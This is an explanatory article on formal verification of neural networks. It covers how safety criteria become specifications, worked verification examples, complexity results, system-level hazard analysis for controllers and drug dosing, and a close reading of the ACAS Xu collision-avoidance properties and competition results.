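# Turning safety criteria into specifications for neural network verification, and when a "mostly safe" network is enough

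## What it means to prove a neural network safe

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network never breaks a given rule. It borrows its methods from formal verification, which does the same for ordinary programs. Interest in it comes from safety-critical uses such as driving, medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong output can kill or injure someone. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, needs the rule as exact constraints on numbers. People usually start with an informal safety criterion instead, such as "do not clear the aircraft when an intruder is directly ahead", and someone has to turn it into inequalities before the verifier can run.

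### Networks and specifications

A verifier treats a neural network as a function from one vector, or list of numbers, to another. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each label. A well-known set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks takes in five numbers, for distance, angles and speeds, and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory to the aircraft. Layers of neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once training has set the weights, the function is fixed, and a person with enough time could compute any output by hand.

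Nobody can prove that such a function is right in every respect. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat or of translating English correctly into Hindi, which is why people train networks for these tasks. Narrower properties can be defined mathematically, such as that a robot stays below a speed limit or that a small change to a photograph does not change its label. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds fairness, such as that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

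Most of the properties that verifiers handle have the same form:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

Here f is the network. A specification, or property, consists of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. P is the set of constraints that determine which inputs the property covers, and Q is the set of constraints that the outputs must satisfy for every covered input. Fairness compares two inputs, but it fits this form if we treat two copies of the network as a single larger network.

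The formula for local robustness, the property that small changes to one chosen input do not change the result, leaves out whether the result is correct. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the precondition is that every component of x lies within a small distance ε of the same component of a reference image. The postcondition is that the network's label for the reference image keeps a higher score than every other label. Neither condition refers to what the image shows, so the property can hold even if the network mislabels the reference image. The proof then establishes that the network gives the same wrong label to every image within ε of the reference.

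### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. Only one of the two terms can be above zero at a time, so y is the distance between the inputs and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to derive this bound by calculation, though a reader can see it at a glance.

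Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ 1.5. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which sends ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
- ReLU cuts off the negative part, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
- The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the calculation does not prove the network safe. The bound is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons' ranges as independent. It therefore allows for both neurons to output 1 together, which cannot happen because each neuron's input is the negative of the other's.

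Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 restores the link between the two neurons. Where x1 is at least x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. Where x1 is less than x2, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so y ≤ 1.5 holds everywhere.

If we tighten the postcondition to y ≤ 0.8, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample because it gives y = 1. One counterexample is enough to refute the property.

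Verifiers for larger networks use the same two steps. In branch and bound, the method Ren and colleagues describe, the program first quickly computes a bound that is sure to contain every true output. If the bound is inconclusive, the program picks one ReLU, splits on the sign of its input, and tries again on each half. The program has proved the property once every branch of the resulting tree has a tight enough bound.

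### Three verdicts

A verifier usually looks for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If it can show that no such input exists, the verdict is "proved". If it finds one, the verdict is "violated", and it returns that input as a counterexample. Many tools print these verdicts as UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") and SAT ("satisfiable"), respectively, and newcomers can easily misread SAT as meaning that the network is safe. The verdict is "unknown" if the bounds were too loose or time ran out.

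| Postcondition | Interval arithmetic alone | With case splitting |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2 | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 1.5 | unknown | proved |
| y ≤ 0.8 | unknown | violated, at (1, 0) |

Interval arithmetic can return "unknown" whether a property is true or false, so that result reflects the limits of the method and gives no information about the network.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true outputs always lie inside the computed range, but it is incomplete, as the middle row of the table shows. *FAME* (2026) likewise distinguishes methods that over-approximate, which can end in a "don't know", from exact solvers, which are complete. Splitting gives completeness for ReLU networks because the network is a linear function within any case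 that fixes the sign of every ReLU's input. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints, can then answer the question exactly for that case.

Soundness and completeness are properties of a method, and a program that implements the method may lack them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved their procedure sound and complete, but they ran it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and they acknowledged that this version did not guarantee soundness. Bugs can also make a verifier give wrong answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes test problems built to expose such bugs. Every problem has a counterexample, some of them deliberately hard to find, so a verifier that answers "proved" probably has a fault.

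### Why checking is hard

The example needed two cases, but a network with n ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ, because each ReLU can be on or off. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, which means up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

A cleverer method might avoid most of the cases, but there is good reason to think that none avoids them for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such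 method exists, though the question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026.

The proof by Katz and colleagues starts from a standard NP-complete puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause comes out true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU then computes a clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these values, and the question is whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. An input that gets there is a solution to the puzzle. (Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

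The two-neuron example leads to the same result with a shorter argument. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds a network from a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point gets an input between 0 and 1, and each line gets a copy of this ReLU pair, which computes the distance between the inputs at its two ends. The network's output is the sum of these distances. Some choice of inputs that are all 0 or 1 gives the largest output, and for such inputs the sum counts the lines whose two ends differ. The maximum output is therefore the largest number of lines that can run between two groups when the points are split in two. Finding that number is an NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT.

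The network for a triangle has three inputs and six ReLUs, and interval arithmetic bounds its output by 6. The true maximum is 2, because two of any three points must land in the same group. Splitting on all three signs lowers the interval bound only to 3. Proving the bound of 2 requires considering the three distances together in each case. If x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3, for example, they add up to 2(x1 − x3), which is at most 2.

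Strictly speaking, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. Bollig shows that proving none exists is coNP-complete. Anyone given a counterexample can confirm it by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may consist of an enormous number of cases.

Several later results rule out ways the problem might have been easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it stays NP-complete for networks with a single input and only four neurons in each layer, if the network can be deep. Soltanalian found that the difficulty does not depend on perfectly aligned weights. Even when random noise is added to every weight, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo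 and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several basic questions about ReLU networks, again under a standard assumption.

All of these are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs were built to be hard to verify. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically like them. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the state of all the others. Still, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

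### How a proof differs from a test

Testing avoids this difficulty because a tester only has to run the network, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The example network violates the postcondition y ≤ 0.99 only in two corners of the input square, near (1, 0) and (0, 1), which together make up one ten-thousandth of the area. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random will miss both corners about nine times in ten, but a complete verifier will find a counterexample.

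Earlier certification work had tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and faulty behaviour can occur between the tested points.

### What a verdict leaves open

"Provably safe" can only mean that the network satisfies a stated specification on every input the specification covers. The proof that y ≤ 1.5 does not establish safety if 1.5 was the wrong limit. It also does not apply if a faulty sensor supplies 1.7 for x1, because that input lies outside the precondition, and with x2 at 0 the output is 1.7. No verifier can determine whether the specification matches what people meant by "safe", because it does not receive the informal criterion.

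There is also the question of what a network is worth when the proof fails or never arrives. A designer who wanted y ≤ 0.8 has a counterexample in hand, and yet the network keeps within the limit on 96% of the input square. People call such a network "mostly safe", and they may mean any of three things:

- A weaker property has a proof: y ≤ 1 holds for every permitted input, although y ≤ 0.8 does not.
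- The property holds on part of the input region: y ≤ 0.8 is true whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 0.8.
- The property holds with a stated probability: if every point of the square is equally likely, y ≤ 0.8 is true with probability 0.96.

The last of these depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they cluster around (1, 0), the same network breaks the limit nearly every time.

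## Deriving a network property from a hazard in the whole system

The limits on y in the small example were arbitrary. A real limit has to come from a hazard in the whole system, such as a car leaving the road, a patient getting too much of a drug, or a bank refusing credit unfairly. The verifier checks only the network, so someone has to work out which property of the network, together with facts about the rest of the system, rules out the hazard.

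### Three properties and the lemmas that join them

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, model the system as an ordinary program s that passes one task to a neural network f. The program works with quantities such as metres and seconds. An embedding function e converts these into the network's input vector, and an unembedding function u converts the output vector back. The hazard then leads to three properties:

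- The program property Ψ describes the whole system, for example "the car never leaves the road".
- The solution property Φ describes the task that the program passes on, in the program's own units.
- The network property Ξ describes the network's input and output vectors. This is the specification that the verifier checks.

Three lemmas join them:

1. Ξ(f). The trained network satisfies the network property.
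2. For every network g, if Ξ(g), then Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network with the network property, once the conversions are added, has the solution property.
3. For every function h, if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)). The system is safe with any component that has the solution property.

A neural network verifier proves only the first lemma. The other two hold for any network, so a team that retrains its network has to redo only the first proof.

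Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, work through the case of a car in a cross-wind. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The controller takes in the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The solution property is:

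if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This expression comes from the equations of motion. The car's next position equals twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus the controller's output, plus the latest shift in the wind. Using sensor readings in place of true positions adds an error of at most 3 × 0.25 metres. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. So if the car was on the road at the last two steps, it stays on the road at every later step.

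Suppose nobody proves the lemma about the system, and the real sensor is off by up to 0.5 metres. The sum becomes 1.25 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.75, and the car can leave the road. The verifier still returns "proved", because the network has not changed.

The lemma about the conversions can also fail without anyone noticing. The embedding function turns a reading x into (x + 4)/8. If the software in the car divides by 10 by mistake, a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.725, which is the correct encoding of 1.8 metres. The car is near the edge of the road, but the controller gives the output meant for a car much closer to the centre.

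Good test results also don't justify assuming the lemma about the network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusting wind. The Zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were uniformly random, so dangerous sequences of gusts hardly ever came up.

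### From a control envelope to a condition on the network

Finding a suitable solution property usually requires deep knowledge of the field. VerSAILLE, the method Teuber and colleagues propose, takes the property from existing work in control theory. It starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that specify which actions are safe in each state but not which safe action to choose. Engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical motion.

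The running example is a car that follows another car, which drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap and w the speed at which the gap closes. The controller chooses an acceleration at least every T seconds and can brake with strength B at most. A car that brakes fully needs a distance of w²/2B to stop closing the gap, so the system can still avoid a crash as long as

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ w².

This condition is an invariant: a controller that follows the envelope never leaves the set of states that satisfy it. Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration a, counted as positive if it makes the gap close faster, has to leave enough room to stop after T seconds:

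2B(p − Tw − ½T²a) > (w + Ta)².

(A further clause deals with cars that stop closing partway through the interval.) With the paper's values of B = 100 and T = 0.1, take a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25:

| Action for the next 0.1 seconds | Gap afterwards | Closing speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 2.50 | 25.0 | 3.13 |
| Brake with strength 22 | 2.61 | 22.8 | 2.60 |
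| Brake with strength 100 | 3.00 | 15.0 | 1.13 |

None of these actions causes a collision within the interval, but after the first one a crash is unavoidable. A property of single outputs can therefore hold without preventing a crash. Suppose the property is that the cars do not touch before the next decision, and it covers every state in which a car that holds its speed stays clear for 0.1 seconds. A network that never brakes satisfies this property on every covered input. But from a gap of 5, it hits the car in front after 0.2 seconds, because its first decision leads to a state that the property does not cover. The envelope's condition avoids this problem because every action it allows leads to another covered state.

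VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a formula that links each state to the permitted actions. The precondition is that the state satisfies the invariant, and the postcondition is that the network's output is one of the permitted actions. If no counterexample exists, the envelope's safety proof carries over to the network with no time limit. The formula contains squares and products, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built N3V, which approximates these terms with linear pieces, runs an ordinary verifier, and checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

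N3V found that a cruise controller with 256 ReLUs took unsafe actions on about 3% of inputs, and some of these actions caused crashes in simulation. The researchers retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions, and repeated this once. N3V then certified the network everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds close to zero, where a backup controller can brake.

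They also analysed networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", no new advisory led to a near collision with an aircraft in level flight. After each of the other six advisories (the analysis left out "clear of conflict"), N3V found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one case, the network tells the pilot to climb, then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. A partial search in which the other aircraft was climbing or descending found failures even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

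The related ACAS Xu networks, which advise on turns, are the standard test case for properties of single advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed whole sequences of the networks' advisories and found that they can end in an unsafe encounter.

An alternative is to verify the network and its surroundings together for a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines two conditions for this: every possible trajectory reaches a goal set, and every trajectory avoids the unsafe states at each step. This approach doesn't require an invariant, but the guarantee ends with the last step, and approximation errors build up over the steps. Teuber and colleagues tested four tools of this kind on 0.009% of the cruise controller's states. Only one could show safety, and it took 711 seconds to do so for 0.1 seconds of driving. N3V analysed the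 retrained network over the full range in 124 seconds.

### A hazard that becomes a linear property

Some hazards can be handled without a special tool for curved constraints. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little lets the infection persist. The paper addresses overdose, requiring that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceed a limit, C_safe.

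Their model treats the body as a single volume of fluid. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Let k be the peak that one unit of the drug produces in a given patient. If c is the concentration when the network chooses the next dose f(c), the property is:

for every c between 0 and C_safe, c + k · f(c) ≤ C_safe.

For a given patient, k is fixed, so the constraint is linear. This property guarantees that an overdose never occurs, provided doses are at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak. The drug from earlier doses is then declining whenever a new dose arrives, so the total can never rise above c + k · f(c).

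A network that never gives more than a trace of the drug would satisfy this property but would not cure patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that a network can meet the specification. The theorem about the whole system also has a gap, because its formula for the total concentration includes only the doses the controller has given, and patients may start with some of the drug in their blood.

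The lemmas also have to fit together. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that the VerSAILLE work combined its proofs about the network and the system by hand. In their approach, a single file supplies the property to both the verifier and a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs), which removes the risk that the two proofs are about slightly different properties. The theorem prover still does not check the verifier's result, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the combined proof.

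### Types of property

Some desired properties can be specified without a model of physical motion. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) is the original survey of the properties people had tried to specify. It lists ten kinds, including requirements on whole systems and on training algorithms. Five of them recur in work on trained networks. Each formula below must hold for all inputs x and, where it appears, x′.

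| Type | Formula | Informal wish |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific rule | if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)) | "In this situation, never do that" |
| Local robustness around x₀ | if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | "Small disturbances to this input should not matter" |
| Global robustness | if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | "Small disturbances should never matter" |
| Monotonicity | if x′ is x with one input increased, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) | "A higher income should not hurt an applicant" |
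| Individual fairness | if x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute, then label(x) = label(x′) | "Gender should not affect the decision" |

Domain-specific rules are the most closely tied to hazards. Examples are the VerSAILLE condition and the ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a rule does not cover situations its author did not think of. It also does not cover what happens after the network's output, unless the rule was derived from an invariant.

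People can specify local robustness without knowledge of the application domain, and they often apply it to image classifiers. It doesn't test whether the original answer was right or cover inputs far from the chosen ones. Seshia and colleagues add that some wrong labels matter much more than others, depending on what the rest of the system does with them.

The last three properties in the table compare two runs of the network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to check them with existing verifiers. They join two copies of the network, then add one small network that generates the inputs to compare and another that tests the outputs.

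If global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to have the same label, the network has to give every input the same label, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other and the label can't change at any step. Boetius and Leue describe several ways to avoid this. The specification can allow the scores to change by a small δ, as in the table, or add an extra label for inputs near a boundary. It can also require Lipschitz continuity, which limits the change in the output to a fixed multiple K of the change in the input. All of these still assume that inputs that are numerically close are also close in meaning.

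Monotonicity requires that a better application not get a worse result, as long as everything else stays equal. It does not determine where the loan threshold should be.

The fairness formula captures direct discrimination. Boetius and Leue call it overly simple because a bank can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network, which is known not to be enough in practice. A stricter version also lets the other inputs vary a little, so that similar people get the same decision. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on two small classifiers for census data. When only the protected attribute changed, they certified 89% of the records for one classifier and 87% for the other. When the other inputs could also vary by up to 0.1, the figures fell to 22% and 27%. These certificates cover inputs near individual records. They do not address group fairness,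 such as whether two groups receive loans at the same rate, because that depends on the whole population of applicants.

A network that refuses every applicant is monotone, globally robust and individually fair. These properties compare runs of the network, so they require consistency, but a consistent network can still be wrong. A specification that uses them also needs at least one domain-specific rule or a measure of accuracy.

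### What to specify, assume and record

The first step is to choose which component to specify. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception. It is much easier to write a requirement for an emergency braking system as a whole. Whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any obstacle must exceed some Δ. Earlier work by members of the same group could use such a requirement to work out where to look for failures of the camera network, but not to derive a specification for it. A controller that takes distances and speeds as inputs is therefore the better candidate for a proof, although the proof assumes that those inputs are correct, as in the cruise control example.

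Assumptions of this sort often go unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that most depend mainly on how the researchers simplified the system and on trust in the resulting model. Many seem to rely on an unstated assumption that sensors are accurate, and few include explicit assumptions about neural components. It helps to state each assumption in numbers, including the range of inputs it covers. Engineers can test whether a sensor is accurate to within 0.25 metres, and reconsider the proof if it is not, but "the sensor works" is too vague to test. VerSAILLE lets designers restrict a proof to the range of values on which they trained the network, and the guarantee then holds only within that range.

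Some hazards will have no property at all, and a list of proved properties does not show which ones. The usual place to record them is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses reusable patterns for such arguments, which link each hazardous behaviour to a safety goal for the neural component. If the list starts from the hazards, the missing properties show up as gaps. For the vancomycin controller it might begin like this:

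| Hazard | Status |
|---|---|
| The controller's doses add up to an overdose | Proved, for the simplified model of the body |
| The drug was already in the blood at the start | Missing from the theorem's total |
| The blood test gives a wrong concentration | Assumed not to happen |
| The patient weighs less than 50 kg | Outside the precondition, so the controller must not run |
| The doses are too small to cure the infection | No property |

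The last hazard needs either its own property, such as a minimum dose for a feverish patient with little of the drug in the blood, or another kind of evidence, such as a clinical trial.

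## Putting numbers on words in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance properties

Once a team has decided what to prove, it has to replace words such as "near" and "directly ahead" with numbers. The field's oldest detailed example is the set of ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. They published every threshold, so a reader can check how much of each property's verbal description is expressed in its inequalities.

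### The networks and their scores

ACAS X is a family of systems for preventing mid-air collisions, designed to improve on the system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, which advises only on turns. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it, and these need less than 3 megabytes.

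Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), from 0 to 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles
- the bearing, which is the angle from the aircraft's nose to the intruder, from −π to π radians
- the relative heading, which is the angle between the two directions of flight, also from −π to π
- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

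Angles increase counterclockwise, so a positive bearing means the intruder is on the left. A relative heading of 0 means both aircraft fly in the same direction, and π or −π means they fly in opposite directions.

Two more quantities determine which network the system uses. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. For example, N3,3 is the network for a previous advisory of "weak right" and a time of 5 seconds.

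The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so a property that says "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score only prevents it from being ranked worst.

### Five properties in words and in numbers

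The table paraphrases five of the ten properties. The last column, calculated from the published definitions, gives the share of one network's input volume that each property covers, where the ranges above define the full volume.

| No. | In words | Precondition in numbers | Postcondition | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Distance at least 55,947.691; own speed at least 1,145; intruder's speed at most 60 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | 1 in 5,000 |
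| 3 | With an intruder directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; bearing −0.06 to 0.06; heading at least 3.10; own speed at least 980; intruder's speed at least 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 1 in 40 million |
| 5 | With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | Distance 250 to 400; bearing 0.2 to 0.4; heading from −π to 0.005 above it; own speed 100 to 400; intruder's speed at most 400 | "Strong right" has the lowest score | 1 in 180 million |
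| 6 | With an intruder far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | Distance 12,000 to 62,000; bearing at least 0.7 to either side; heading from −π to 0.005 above it; any speeds | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises that again or "clear of conflict" | Any distance; bearing −π to −0.75π; heading −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds at least 600 | One of those two has the lowest score | 1 in 900 |

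The same word can stand for very different numbers. "Near" means 250 to 400 feet in property 5, but a "nearby" intruder in property 9 is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away. "Far away" starts at 12,000 feet in property 6 and at 36,000 feet in property 10.

"Large vertical separation" is expressed by the choice of network, the one for 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost, rather than by an inequality. Because this is a time rather than a height, two aircraft that are far apart vertically but closing fast may not qualify.

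Some preconditions also contain restrictions that the verbal descriptions don't mention. Property 6 covers only faraway intruders flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction, though its wording doesn't limit their heading. Property 8 requires the intruder to be behind and to the right. Property 5 describes the intruder as "approaching from the left", but its numbers restrict it to an aircraft flying the opposite way on a nearly parallel track, roughly 50 to 160 feet to the left. They exclude the case the phrase suggests, an aircraft crossing from left to right, which would have a relative heading of about −π/2.

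Katz and colleagues do not explain where the thresholds came from. Developers commonly rescale a network's inputs to a standard range, and the speed thresholds look like round numbers on such a scale, converted back to feet per second. In property 3, 980 and 960 each lie exactly 30% of the speed range above its midpoint. In property 2, 1,145 lies exactly 45% of the range above the midpoint and 60 exactly 45% below. If the thresholds were chosen this way, nobody derived them from how aircraft fly. Property 2 applies only if the unmanned aircraft is flying at 780 miles per hour or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder at no more than 41.

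### How much property 3 covers

Property 3 is the formal version of "do not clear the aircraft when an intruder is directly ahead". To find its share of the input volume, divide the width of each condition by the full range of that input:

- Distance: 300 / 60,760 = 0.00494
- Bearing: 0.12 / 6.283 = 0.0191
- Relative heading: 0.0416 / 6.283 = 0.00662
- Own speed: 220 / 1,100 = 0.2
- Intruder's speed: 240 / 1,200 = 0.2

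Multiplied together, these give 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 40 million.

A property about imminent danger can reasonably cover a small share of the input volume, because most of that volume consists of harmless situations that the property should leave out. Volume also doesn't measure how often a situation occurs. The problem with this property is that it leaves out most of the dangerous situations.

The two speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in 0.93 seconds or less. In that time, even a strong, immediate turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The proof therefore covers the last second before the aircraft meet, when the advisory can hardly make a difference, but not the same encounter a few seconds earlier, when a turn would still help.

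The heading condition leaves out half of the head-on encounters even within that last second. The property requires a relative heading of at least 3.10, and the scale ends at π (about 3.1416), where it wraps around to −π. The property therefore covers intruders heading up to 2.4 degrees to one side of the exact opposite direction, but none heading to the other side. For example, it covers a heading of 3.14 but not −3.14, although the two directions differ by only 2π − 6.28 ≈ 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees.

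This gap matters because the network receives 3.14 and −3.14 as opposite ends of the scale. It need not treat them alike, so a proof for one does not cover the other. Requiring a heading of either at least 3.10 or at most −3.10 fixes this. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 have the reverse problem, since they cover only headings just above −π.

Property 4, which covers a slower aircraft ahead flying in the same direction, fixes the relative heading at exactly 0, so its input region has no volume. If the heading is off by a thousandth of a radian, as it nearly always would be in flight, the proof does not apply.

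### What the verifiers found

Katz and colleagues ran their verifier, Reluplex, on the properties in 2017, but checked some of them on only some of the networks. The annual competition for verifiers now includes properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, a total of 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved every problem within the 116-second limit. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

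Their detailed results number the problems but don't name the properties, so the last column below assumes that the problems follow the benchmark's order. This assumption fits the totals.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | Proved on all 45 |
| 2 | Violated on 35 of 36 | Violated on 39 of 45 |
| 3 and 4 | Proved on all 42 tested | Proved on the same 42, violated on the other 3 |
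| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | Timed out | Violated |
| 8 | Violated | Violated |

Verifiers have become much faster, and the hard part for these networks is now interpreting the results. Reluplex spent about four and a half days proving property 1 on 41 networks, and 50 hours on property 6. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which finished the properties on which Reluplex had timed out. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, tools proved a typical case of property 1 in 2 to 19 seconds. In 2026, PyRAT needed less than 3 seconds for each of the 45 cases of property 1 and about 10 seconds for property 6.

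### When a counterexample points to the network, and when it doesn't

The counterexample to Property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The disagreement was easy to recognize as a fault in the network because the table was an independent record of what the network should have done.

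Property 2 failed for almost all of the 36 networks tested, and this time the researchers attributed the failures to the property, reporting that the behaviour was "later determined to be acceptable". The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36. An aircraft that is already turning may therefore be told to keep turning even if the intruder is far away.

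This explanation is incomplete. A bias towards repeating "weak left" explains why "clear of conflict" might not come first, but property 2 fails only if "clear of conflict" comes last, behind even the turns in the opposite direction. In the 2026 results, property 2 also fails on five networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", N1,2 to N1,6. The bias should favour "clear of conflict" in those networks, so it cannot explain their failures.

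Other researchers treat the same failures as faults. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) includes a task to repair 34 networks that violate property 2. The original training data was unavailable, so the researchers sampled inputs at random and used the old network's scores as the reference except where they violated the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calculates that at least 2.35% of the covered inputs violate the property on one network, N2,7, and presents this as relevant to safety. A verifier can't determine whether these violations are unsafe or acceptable.

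Properties 3 and 4 show how a sound rule can fail outside the situations it was meant for. In 2017, the researchers left out N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 without giving a reason. These networks handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds. The competition includes them, and they are the only networks that violate the two properties. In property 3, the aircraft pass each other within a second, long before they could be at the same height. "Clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer there, so the six violations probably reflect a precondition that is too broad.

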